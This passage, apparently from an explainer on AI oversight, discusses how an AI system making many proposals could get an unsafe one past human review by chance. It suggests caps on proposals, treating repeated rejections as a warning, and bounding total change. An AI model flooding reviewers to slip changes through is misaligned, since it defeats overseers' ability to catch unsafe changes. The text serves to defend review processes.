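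An AI system can also make far more proposals than a person, so an unsafe one is more likely to pass review by chance, as with repeated updates to medical software. Reviewers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of proposals and treating a run of rejections as a warning about the proposer. A cap on total change from the first approved *S* and *M* would limit the harm from any unsafe changes they miss, at least for the quantities the cap covers.
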